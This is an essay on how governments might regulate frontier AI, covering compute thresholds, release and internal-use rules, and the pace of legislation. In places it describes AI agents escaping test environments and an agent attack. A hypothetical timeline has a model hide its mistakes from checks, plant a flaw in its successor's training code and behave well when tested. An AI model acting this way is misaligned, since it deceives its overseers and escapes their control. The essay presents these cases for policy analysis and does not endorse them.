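A rule helps prevent a harm if it requires someone to guard against that harm beforehand. It punishes a harm if someone can be penalized afterward, and misses a harm if a developer can cause it without breaking the rule. The comparison below covers only rules already in force, so it leaves out the Hawley and Murphy bill.

| Harm | Privacy rules | Security rules |
|---|---|---|
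| Data leak | Help to prevent it and punish a careless company | Help to prevent it and punish a hacker |
| Theft of weights | Miss it, unless the weights contain personal data | Help to prevent it and punish a thief the police can catch |
| Criminal misuse | Miss most of it, but punish misuse of personal data | Help to prevent it through safeguards and punish the user |
| An agent leaving its test environment | Miss it, unless the agent takes personal data | Help to prevent it, with doubtful coverage of internal models; punishment is uncertain |
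| A developer training a system with harmful aims | Miss it | Miss the training, but may punish a later attack |
| A successor built without review | Miss it | Miss it |

Security rules work best when the harm would also hurt the developer. A developer loses a valuable product if its model is stolen and is embarrassed if an agent escapes, so a regulator is mostly pushing it to do more of what it already wants to do. They work less well when the danger comes from the developer's own plans. Protecting the weights at SL5 would not stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to help seize power, and it could leave fewer employees in a position to notice.

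A model can also develop harmful aims by accident, through misalignment. Computer-crime law does not apply until the system attacks something. If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, the AI Act's wider duty to assess serious risks might expose the problem earlier. But that duty concerns how the model behaves, and a developer could meet every requirement about theft and access without examining the model's aims.

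If a company permits an AI model to build its successor on the company's own computers, nothing leaves the company's systems and no one gains unauthorized access. The developer could therefore meet the strictest security standard even if no person had reviewed how the new model was being trained.

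## Deciding when to act

Existing rules leave a gap when a developer lets its model build a successor on the company's own computers. A government could create new powers to close this gap now, before anyone has shown that such a model is dangerous, or it could wait for better evidence.

The argument for acting early has three premises:

1. Some of the harm that frontier AI could cause is irreversible.
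2. AI systems become more capable faster than governments make law.
3. Clear evidence of danger may come too late for a government to use it.

The argument for regulating early depends on three conditions. The harm cannot be undone, lawmakers work more slowly than developers, and evidence of danger may come too late. If people could undo the harm, a government could legislate after the first disaster, as many did with cars and aircraft. If lawmakers worked as fast as developers, or if evidence reliably came early, waiting would add little risk.

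The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody can reverse an extinction or recall stolen model weights. But it does not establish how likely such harm is, and delay can also do permanent damage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. A rule that slowed medical research could lead to similar deaths, although a government could later correct the rule.

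### Collingridge's dilemma

The third premise is older than modern AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are obvious, change is slow and expensive.

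His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, changing cars meant changing the many other things that depended on them.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because a young technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only when people use it on a large scale. A rule that keeps a model out of use until officials understand its effects would therefore block some of the experience they need to understand them. Laboratory tests can replace some of that experience, but they carry risks too, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

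Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they can correct quickly and cheaply, though people often cite his dilemma as a reason to regulate early. He called such decisions corrigible, and favored them because he thought nobody could reliably predict what a new technology would do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several related strategies from his work, such as keeping other options open and making experts less dogmatic.

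Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money. To decide how much of it to buy, a government needs some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge said it could not have one. Croy thinks that for most technologies, what we know lies somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Frontier AI is probably one of these technologies. Forecasters cannot reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe, but developers have already seen their agents get around controls.

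### How far AI advances while lawmakers work

The EU AI Act shows how long legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and EU lawmakers adopted it in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. Parekh's *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on a New York Times investigation, notes that the proposal came 18 months before ChatGPT and dealt with uses such as facial recognition.

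One way to measure AI progress is by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the recent doubling time was about four months.

Dividing the delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, and raising two to that number gives the total growth.

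| Delay | Doublings, at one every 7 months | Growth in task length | Doublings, at one every 4 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 3 | 8 times |
| 24 months | 3.4 | 11 times | 6 | 64 times |
| 64 months | 9.1 | 565 times | 16 | 65,536 times |

Suppose that models can do one-hour tasks when a government proposes a law, and that enforcement begins 64 months later. If task length doubles every seven months, models will by then be doing tasks that would take a person about 14 working weeks. If it doubles every four months, the tasks would take a person more than 30 working years. Even if the law took only one year, models could do tasks three to eight times as long as when it was proposed.

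The figures for 64 months are arithmetic, not forecasts. Nobody has tested a model on a task that takes 30 years, and the trend could slow or break long before models reach that length. The tested tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check. A model that fails half the time is also too unreliable for much real work. Task length does not measure a model's tendency to cause harm or the quality of its developer's safeguards.

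A law can still be useful after models improve. For example, a duty to report every attack by an AI agent makes sense whether the agent can work for an hour or a month. Delay most harms rules that depend on a fixed number or a particular technique, because that number or technique may no longer fit the models that exist when the rules take effect.

In the United States, one year looks optimistic. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill in April 2026 that would require safety testing. According to Parekh, it had stalled five months later along with dozens of other proposals, and the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation before 2027.

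### Warnings from inside the industry

Anthropic has changed its position on when to regulate as the evidence has changed. In 2023 and 2024 it thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but it could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) cites Collingridge's dilemma to explain why the company did not push for strict rules then. A law written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53.

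By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities threatened banks and critical infrastructure. He proposed that governments regulate frontier models like aircraft. They would require testing and audits, and could block or reverse a release.

In September Amodei went further and argued that developers must slow down. He said recursive self-improvement was already speeding up AI progress and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, and feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

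He does not want companies to stop training models. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer and have nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

Amodei also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those problems. He compares studying them in such models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is a good reason not to treat every earlier call for a pause as equally sound.

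His forecast is harder to rely on. He presents it as a worry, and he runs Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome because a coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve the lead of the developers already in front. He acknowledges that critics accuse the company of seeking rules that suit it. But if he is even roughly right, the danger could come between March and September 2027, when Congress may have only just voted.

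Many employees share his concern about preparation. In July 2026, 1,224 people at frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that using AI to do AI research could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this reluctance to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

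The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but it did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. According to a count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and people who did not sign may still have agreed.

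Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too mild. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the cautious wording allowed so many people to sign.

Academics had raised the problem of speed before these incidents. Researchers from North America, Europe and China, including Bengio and Hinton, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024.

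The events of 2026 weaken the third premise a little, because a serious warning did arrive before a catastrophe. In September, the sponsors of three state AI laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). But Congress had evidence and did not act on it. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on federal testing of AI systems, while the House prepared to leave for six weeks without taking up the issue. Lawmakers can waste even early evidence if they begin drafting only after they see it.

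### The case for waiting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case against early restrictions. They expect AI to spread and change society gradually, as electricity did, and argue that governments should not plan around an imminent superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor object first to using estimates of extinction risk to justify a law. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from the rules of the game. Nobody has a record of similar events or an exact model for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgments that vary enormously. They think it is illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

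But the lack of a reliable estimate does not mean the risk is small, and legislators still have to decide without one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

They also object that early rules often aim at the wrong target, because legislators have to divide a technology into categories before they know which ones matter. A law might label all AI used in insurance as high-risk, for example, although one program decides whether to pay a claim and another only converts scanned forms into text. Companies then organise themselves around these categories, even when better products or forms of human oversight become possible. The AI Act supports this concern, since its first draft predated the systems that now cause the most alarm.

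In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that such powers tend to grow. Rivals can match a leading model within months, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict more and more models, and eventually what researchers could publish. They ask supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop.

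They give the example of encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

That history shows that a government can restrict a useful technology by mistake and later change course. How easily it can do so depends partly on the type of rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an executive order on AI safety that his predecessor had signed less than 15 months earlier (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A statute is harder to remove because the legislature has to vote again.

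Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer that governments invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people who find flaws in hospital software, or screen orders for the biological materials needed to make a virus. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and would not require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous.

A government worried about misuse should build resilience in any case. Resilience is less convincing as the only answer to loss of control, because a system that can anticipate and evade people may also get past their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as releasing more models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

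They also support some regulation, including transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They most strongly criticize interventions that act on harms nobody has demonstrated, burden companies that did not cause them, and bypass normal lawmaking. A law about developers whose own agents escape doesn't fit this description well, because the harm has already happened on a small scale, the developer is directly responsible, and a legislature would have debated the rule.

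### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration rejects mandatory rules for frontier models. Trump has called the danger of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and has said that regulation would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation".

The administration's main policy is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified method for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses this method to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

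The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval for developing or releasing a model. The US Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that is excellent at AI research but poor at hacking could remain outside the scheme.

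Despite the president's language, the order acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. Ten days after he signed it, officials acted on those concerns by issuing the export-control directive against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities.

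This episode weakens the case for waiting. The United States had declined to create a permanent power over frontier models, but when officials became alarmed, they intervened anyway, using a law designed to control exports. Companies had little way of knowing beforehand which model abilities would alarm officials or what would satisfy them.

### Powers enacted now and triggered later

A government can also pass a law now that has little effect until a model reaches a stated level of capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes commitments of this kind. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must delay releasing or developing it until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky had previously worked with METR to persuade companies to adopt such policies.

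His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model whose advice could give a college-educated person with no relevant expertise perhaps more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, given six months and about $50,000. The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that stop even a determined user from getting this advice, and to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must not release the model or even keep it.

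Nobody can safely test whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, so developers use easier tests. A model that cannot answer basic questions about biology, for example, probably cannot give that guidance. Scores can overstate the danger if the model has memorised the answers, or understate it if the testers did not use the model well. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin by making the protections compulsory once tests show that a model is close to having the ability.

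Basing restrictions on what a model can do lets people agree on a law even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year will expect the protections to apply soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away will expect developers to do little more than run tests. This approach also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, since the restrictions don't depend on a guess about the probability of extinction.

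In September 2024 Karnofsky thought it too early to write specific commitments into law. He expected companies to experiment first and suggested that the methods might be ready for regulation in about two years, or roughly now. He acknowledged that tests may never fully rule out a dangerous ability, that the triggers may not cover risks nobody has imagined, and that the method may not be ready in time if AI advances very quickly. He also wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing for large profits. Karnofsky (2024) returned to the question of triggers that December.

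*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a sharper objection. It imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and companies have carried on. The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone can invent a trigger after seeing the result. But there is a real danger that a developer will reinterpret its promise once releasing a valuable product would break it.

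A statute deals with this better than a promise, provided the restriction begins automatically when an independent body finds that a model has met the condition. If the legislature has to vote again at that point, most of the delay returns. Collingridge's advice also suggests that the regulator should be able to revise the tests as it learns more, and that the law should expire after some years unless the legislature renews it. The law could then lapse just as it becomes necessary, but an expiry date would make a mistaken rule much easier to remove.

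The time saved could be considerable. Suppose the regulator already has its powers and needs three months to test a model and issue an order. Even if task length doubles every four months, it will double less than once in that time, compared with 16 times over the history of the AI Act. The saving depends on the regulator having enough qualified staff before the trigger is met. According to Parekh, the European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 staff, and the EU appointed its scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, two months before enforcement began.

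## Choosing which stage of development to regulate

A government that creates powers in advance must specify the stage at which they apply. Officials could intervene at any stage from the purchase of chips to customers' use of the finished model. Intervening earlier leaves more time to prevent harm, but officials then know less about what the model can do.

### Chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, made by a handful of companies, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Officials can count chips sold and power consumed without asking what anyone is building. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can track these resources to see which companies are scaling up pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text.

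But the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or train a model that will help build its successor. Chips also pass from one owner to another. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a Singapore-based data centre company that buys heavily from the chipmaker Nvidia faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Closer monitoring would reveal more, but it would also expose the business secrets of cloud customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

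Members of both parties in Congress support hardware rules, including tighter export controls on AI chips. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed disclosure requirements for data centres, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A government can use these rules to learn who might be training a frontier model, but it would need other rules to learn whether the model is dangerous.

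### The company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Its sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law can then cover everything risky the company does, including how it screens staff, guards research secrets and uses its own models.

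Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Similarly, if a frontier developer lets a misaligned model train new models or oversee its computer security, one fault can spread through the whole company.

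If the law covers companies whose spending exceeds a set limit, officials can check that spending in company accounts. Spending also changes more slowly than the technology, and a high limit exempts start-ups. No one has to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, because the law can require a company to report any decision likely to make its systems much more capable.

A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. With only five to ten US firms at the frontier, such splitting would also be easy to spot.

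A more serious problem is that a $1 billion spending threshold would not cover a firm that spends $50 million to reproduce an ability that cost the leaders billions. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They would still keep the company-based rules, because the leading developers would face risks of their own.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, partly takes this approach. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines spending on AI development and a class of "very large frontier developer". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The executive branch is also considering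 an industry body whose rules would legally bind its members. In the version Lawfare describes, every frontier developer would have to follow those rules.

A spending threshold determines which companies a law covers, but the law must also specify which of their decisions require a test, a report or permission.

### The start of training

Most laws on frontier AI determine which models their rules apply to by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its strictest class. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times higher.

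For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. The formula multiplies by 6 because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

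A developer can do this calculation before training starts. With 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, so requiring developers to notify the government at the start could give officials almost five months to prepare. Caputo adds that regulators can roughly predict how large an advance to expect from the "scaling laws" of pretraining, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

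Notification costs a developer little. A rule that halted training would cost far more because expensive chips would sit idle. Officials would also have weak grounds for a halt before there was a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous traits are likely to emerge during training, which is also when they are hardest to measure.

### Why compute thresholds wear out

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. It would be just as capable, but it would fall below California's threshold and only slightly above Europe's.

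Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to train models that exceed a fixed compute threshold but are no longer near the frontier. The threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model while burdening developers of ordinary ones.

Improvements after pretraining weaken the threshold further. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it gets more computing time for each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts later rounds of training towards its total, but not the computing a finished model uses to answer questions.

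Developers and regulators can also disagree about which compute counts toward the threshold. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, or a developer may train several versions and discard all but one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that a developer could game the threshold if the law ignored this repeated and discarded work.

Compute thresholds also become less reliable as AI gets better at AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. The successor could be more capable than the original yet fall outside the law.

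Lawmakers can revise the threshold, but some have made this much easier than others. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission change its thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require a joint resolution of Congress for a new definition.

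A compute threshold is a poor measure of which models are dangerous, but it is still an easy way to decide which developers must notify the government. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept combining a compute threshold with company-level regulation as a sensible intermediate step, so that training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law.

### Internal use

Officials can see almost nothing of how a developer uses its models internally. They would need the developer to tell them which models can change the company's code or start experiments, what those models may do without a person's approval, and how they performed in tests.

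A rule at this stage could require a developer to test a model before giving it access to research tools. In September 2026, organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the Senate for something similar. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", and for compulsory independent audits.

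Evaluating internal models before developers use them to build successors has some appeal outside the safety movement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, but he finds such evaluations practical in principle. He asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough.

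A rule that required approval for each version of a model would obstruct the work that makes models safer, because engineers produce many versions during training and have to run them to find faults. Legislators could exempt tests in a closed environment and apply the rule only when a model gets access to the company's real code or training systems. After the Hugging Face attack, they would also need to specify how secure that environment must be.

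An internal-use rule comes too late for an agent that escapes during training, and does nothing about a developer that has published its weights. It also relies more than a release rule on developers disclosing their models honestly, because customers won't notice an undeclared model.

### Release

Release is much easier to see, because the developer announces the product and anyone can check the date. Testers can also examine a finished model. Delaying a release makes customers wait for useful products and costs the developer sales, but it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals while officials test it. Most US proposals focus on this stage, though they would give the government different powers.

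Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would cover a developer once it took steps to start training a system using more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day.

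The bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A developer could use a model for internal research before anyone had tested it, as long as the developer answered the department's requests. It could also release a model that did badly in testing, because the bill requires participation but sets no pass mark. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* supports the bill partly because it would give the government information about these models. Automated AI development appears in the bill only as one of the subjects for a report to Congress.

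Warner has a different reason for acting before release. He calls talk of human extinction "over the top" but worries that agents could take over a bank or a hospital. He said of a rival bill built largely around incident reports, "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back" (Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*).

His July 2026 Secure A.I. Development Act would require a developer to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before the model enters commerce (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). He later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*).

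That second bill is probably the one Warner asked the Senate to pass in September. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) describes it as requiring safety tests before companies release new models. A Republican objection blocked the bill, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. Under it, MeriTalk reports, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met those standards before release. Cantwell also wants continuous testing, and the dangers she lists include agents that escape secure test environments. If a bill based on her framework required testing from the start of internal use, it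 would reach further than the other two.

Her framework matters more now because Democrats won both chambers in November, and she could return as the committee's chair. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner would have to reintroduce theirs.

Senators in both parties have also discussed letting the government block the release of an unsafe model, a decision the company could challenge in court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). ARI objects that the FRONTIER Act has no such check and leaves developers to decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat.

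### End use

Rules on end use apply when someone uses a model, for example to choose job applicants or approve loans. Regulators can see the decision and the person it affected, and a banking regulator already knows how to recognize an unfair loan. Lorica prefers to start with existing laws for each industry. Reuters reported that President Trump has also said existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

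These rules can cost more than they seem to, because a frontier model has millions of users and only a few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required written risk plans for any AI that materially affected someone's access to work or services. An employer might have needed such a plan to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill would not have required anyone to check whether the underlying model was deceptive.

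### Where the laws apply

The EU AI Act applies mainly to models that a developer places on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear about the model during training. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

SB 53 applies earlier, once a developer has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report on internal use, and even they do not need the state's approval to use or release a model.

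ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states with laws that require such frameworks. The other two are New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois, with SB 315. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A state can therefore regulate internal use and still let the developer decide how much protection is enough.

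| Law or proposal | Before release | At release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice when training compute reaches 10^25; doubtful coverage of purely internal models | Developer must assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and risk summaries that cover internal use | Developer publishes a report on the model |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, broadly on California's pattern | The framework still applies |
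| Hawley and Blumenthal | Developer joins the federal programme and hands over information on request | No release unless the developer has complied |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim | No known duty | Safety tests |
| Cantwell | Continuous testing, perhaps including internal models | Independent audit |

### One model over 100 days

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of stage matters. A company finishes training a model on day 0, lets it write code and run experiments for a successor on day 10, and releases it to the public on day 100.

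Suppose that, 20 days before training ended, the model learned to hide its mistakes from automatic checks. On day 40, it puts a hidden flaw in the code that will train its successor. The company starts that training on day 70.

| Day | Event | Training rule | Internal-use rule | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -20 | Model learns to hide mistakes | Could catch it if checks continue during training | Too early | Too early |
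| 10 | Model starts research | No new check | Testers examine the model first | No check |
| 40 | Model plants the flaw | No new check | Reviewers could find it in the code | No check |
| 70 | Successor's training starts | Applies if the successor is above the threshold | Could require a review first | No check |
| 100 | Public release | No new check | Earlier test results may help | Testers examine the model first |

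If the release rule required access 21 days in advance, as Warner's July bill would, officials would receive the model on day 79. By then the model would have done 69 days of research, and the company would have been training the successor for nine days. Officials might discover the deception and block the release, but the successor's training would continue because nobody was trying to release it yet.

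An internal-use rule would bring testers in before day 10. If they started on day 0 and needed 30 days, research would begin on day 30, 20 days later than without the rule. The testers might miss the deception, particularly if the model detected the test and behaved well as a result. The rule could therefore also require people to review the model's changes to the successor's code, giving them another chance to find the flaw.

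A training rule would have alerted officials long before day 0, but they could only have checked the company's plans and the abilities the model had shown so far. The rule would apply again on day 70 unless the first model had reduced the computation needed for training. If the first model took 10^26 operations to train and its successor took a tenth as many, the successor would fall below California's threshold.

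A rule on end use would have no effect until customers received the model on day 100. It might help a hospital decide whether to trust the model with patients, but the hospital could not discover what the model had done to its successor.

### Why self-improvement points to internal use

A developer can use a model to speed up AI research without ever releasing it to customers. It might even earn more by keeping the model private, since rivals can't use or copy a model they can't access. The Hugging Face attack has already shown that a company's most troublesome model may be one it never meant to sell.

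A strict release rule could give companies a reason to hold back their most capable systems if they must pass expensive tests to sell a model but can use it internally without any. The public would then know less about frontier AI, and companies could still use those systems to build stronger ones.

Release rules remain the better protection against misuse by customers. Far more people can misuse a public model than an internal one, and a developer can watch its own staff more closely than it can watch millions of outside users. A government that fears both misuse and loss of control needs rules for both internal use and release. The rules for internal use can be narrow, covering large developers and models that do substantial AI research. A company-based trigger can determine who must comply.

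### Could rules on end use be enough?

Supporters of end-use rules can reply that a model causes harm only when someone uses it, so the law should deal with harmful uses and leave research alone. This approach has worked for many general-purpose tools, and it doesn't require officials to predict what a new model will do.

The reply assumes that users can recognise and control the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that deception and misaligned goals can become part of a model during training, where users have little chance of detecting them. The users may also be the victims. A law that tells a business how to use an AI agent responsibly does little good if the agent is trying to defraud the business.

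Regulators could respond by treating the developer as a user too. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that end-use rules could cover a company that used its own model to trade on financial markets. Such rules could also cover AI research, by requiring tests before a model writes training code and limiting what it may do alone. But these rules would in effect regulate internal use, and legislators would still have to decide how much of the research a model may do before the rules apply.

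## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

The case for regulating internal use rests largely on recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that this machine could design a better one, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumed the process could repeat, with each machine building the next.

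*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the explosion Good predicted might not happen. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the research may depend on something that smarter machines cannot quickly supply, such as more chips.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance, gave this example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months. Its discoveries double the efficiency of its own software, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling is harder and takes four papers. Two researchers can write those in two months, so progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If that doubling took eight papers instead, they would need four months, and progress would slow down.

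Economists express the same contest in a formula adapted from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

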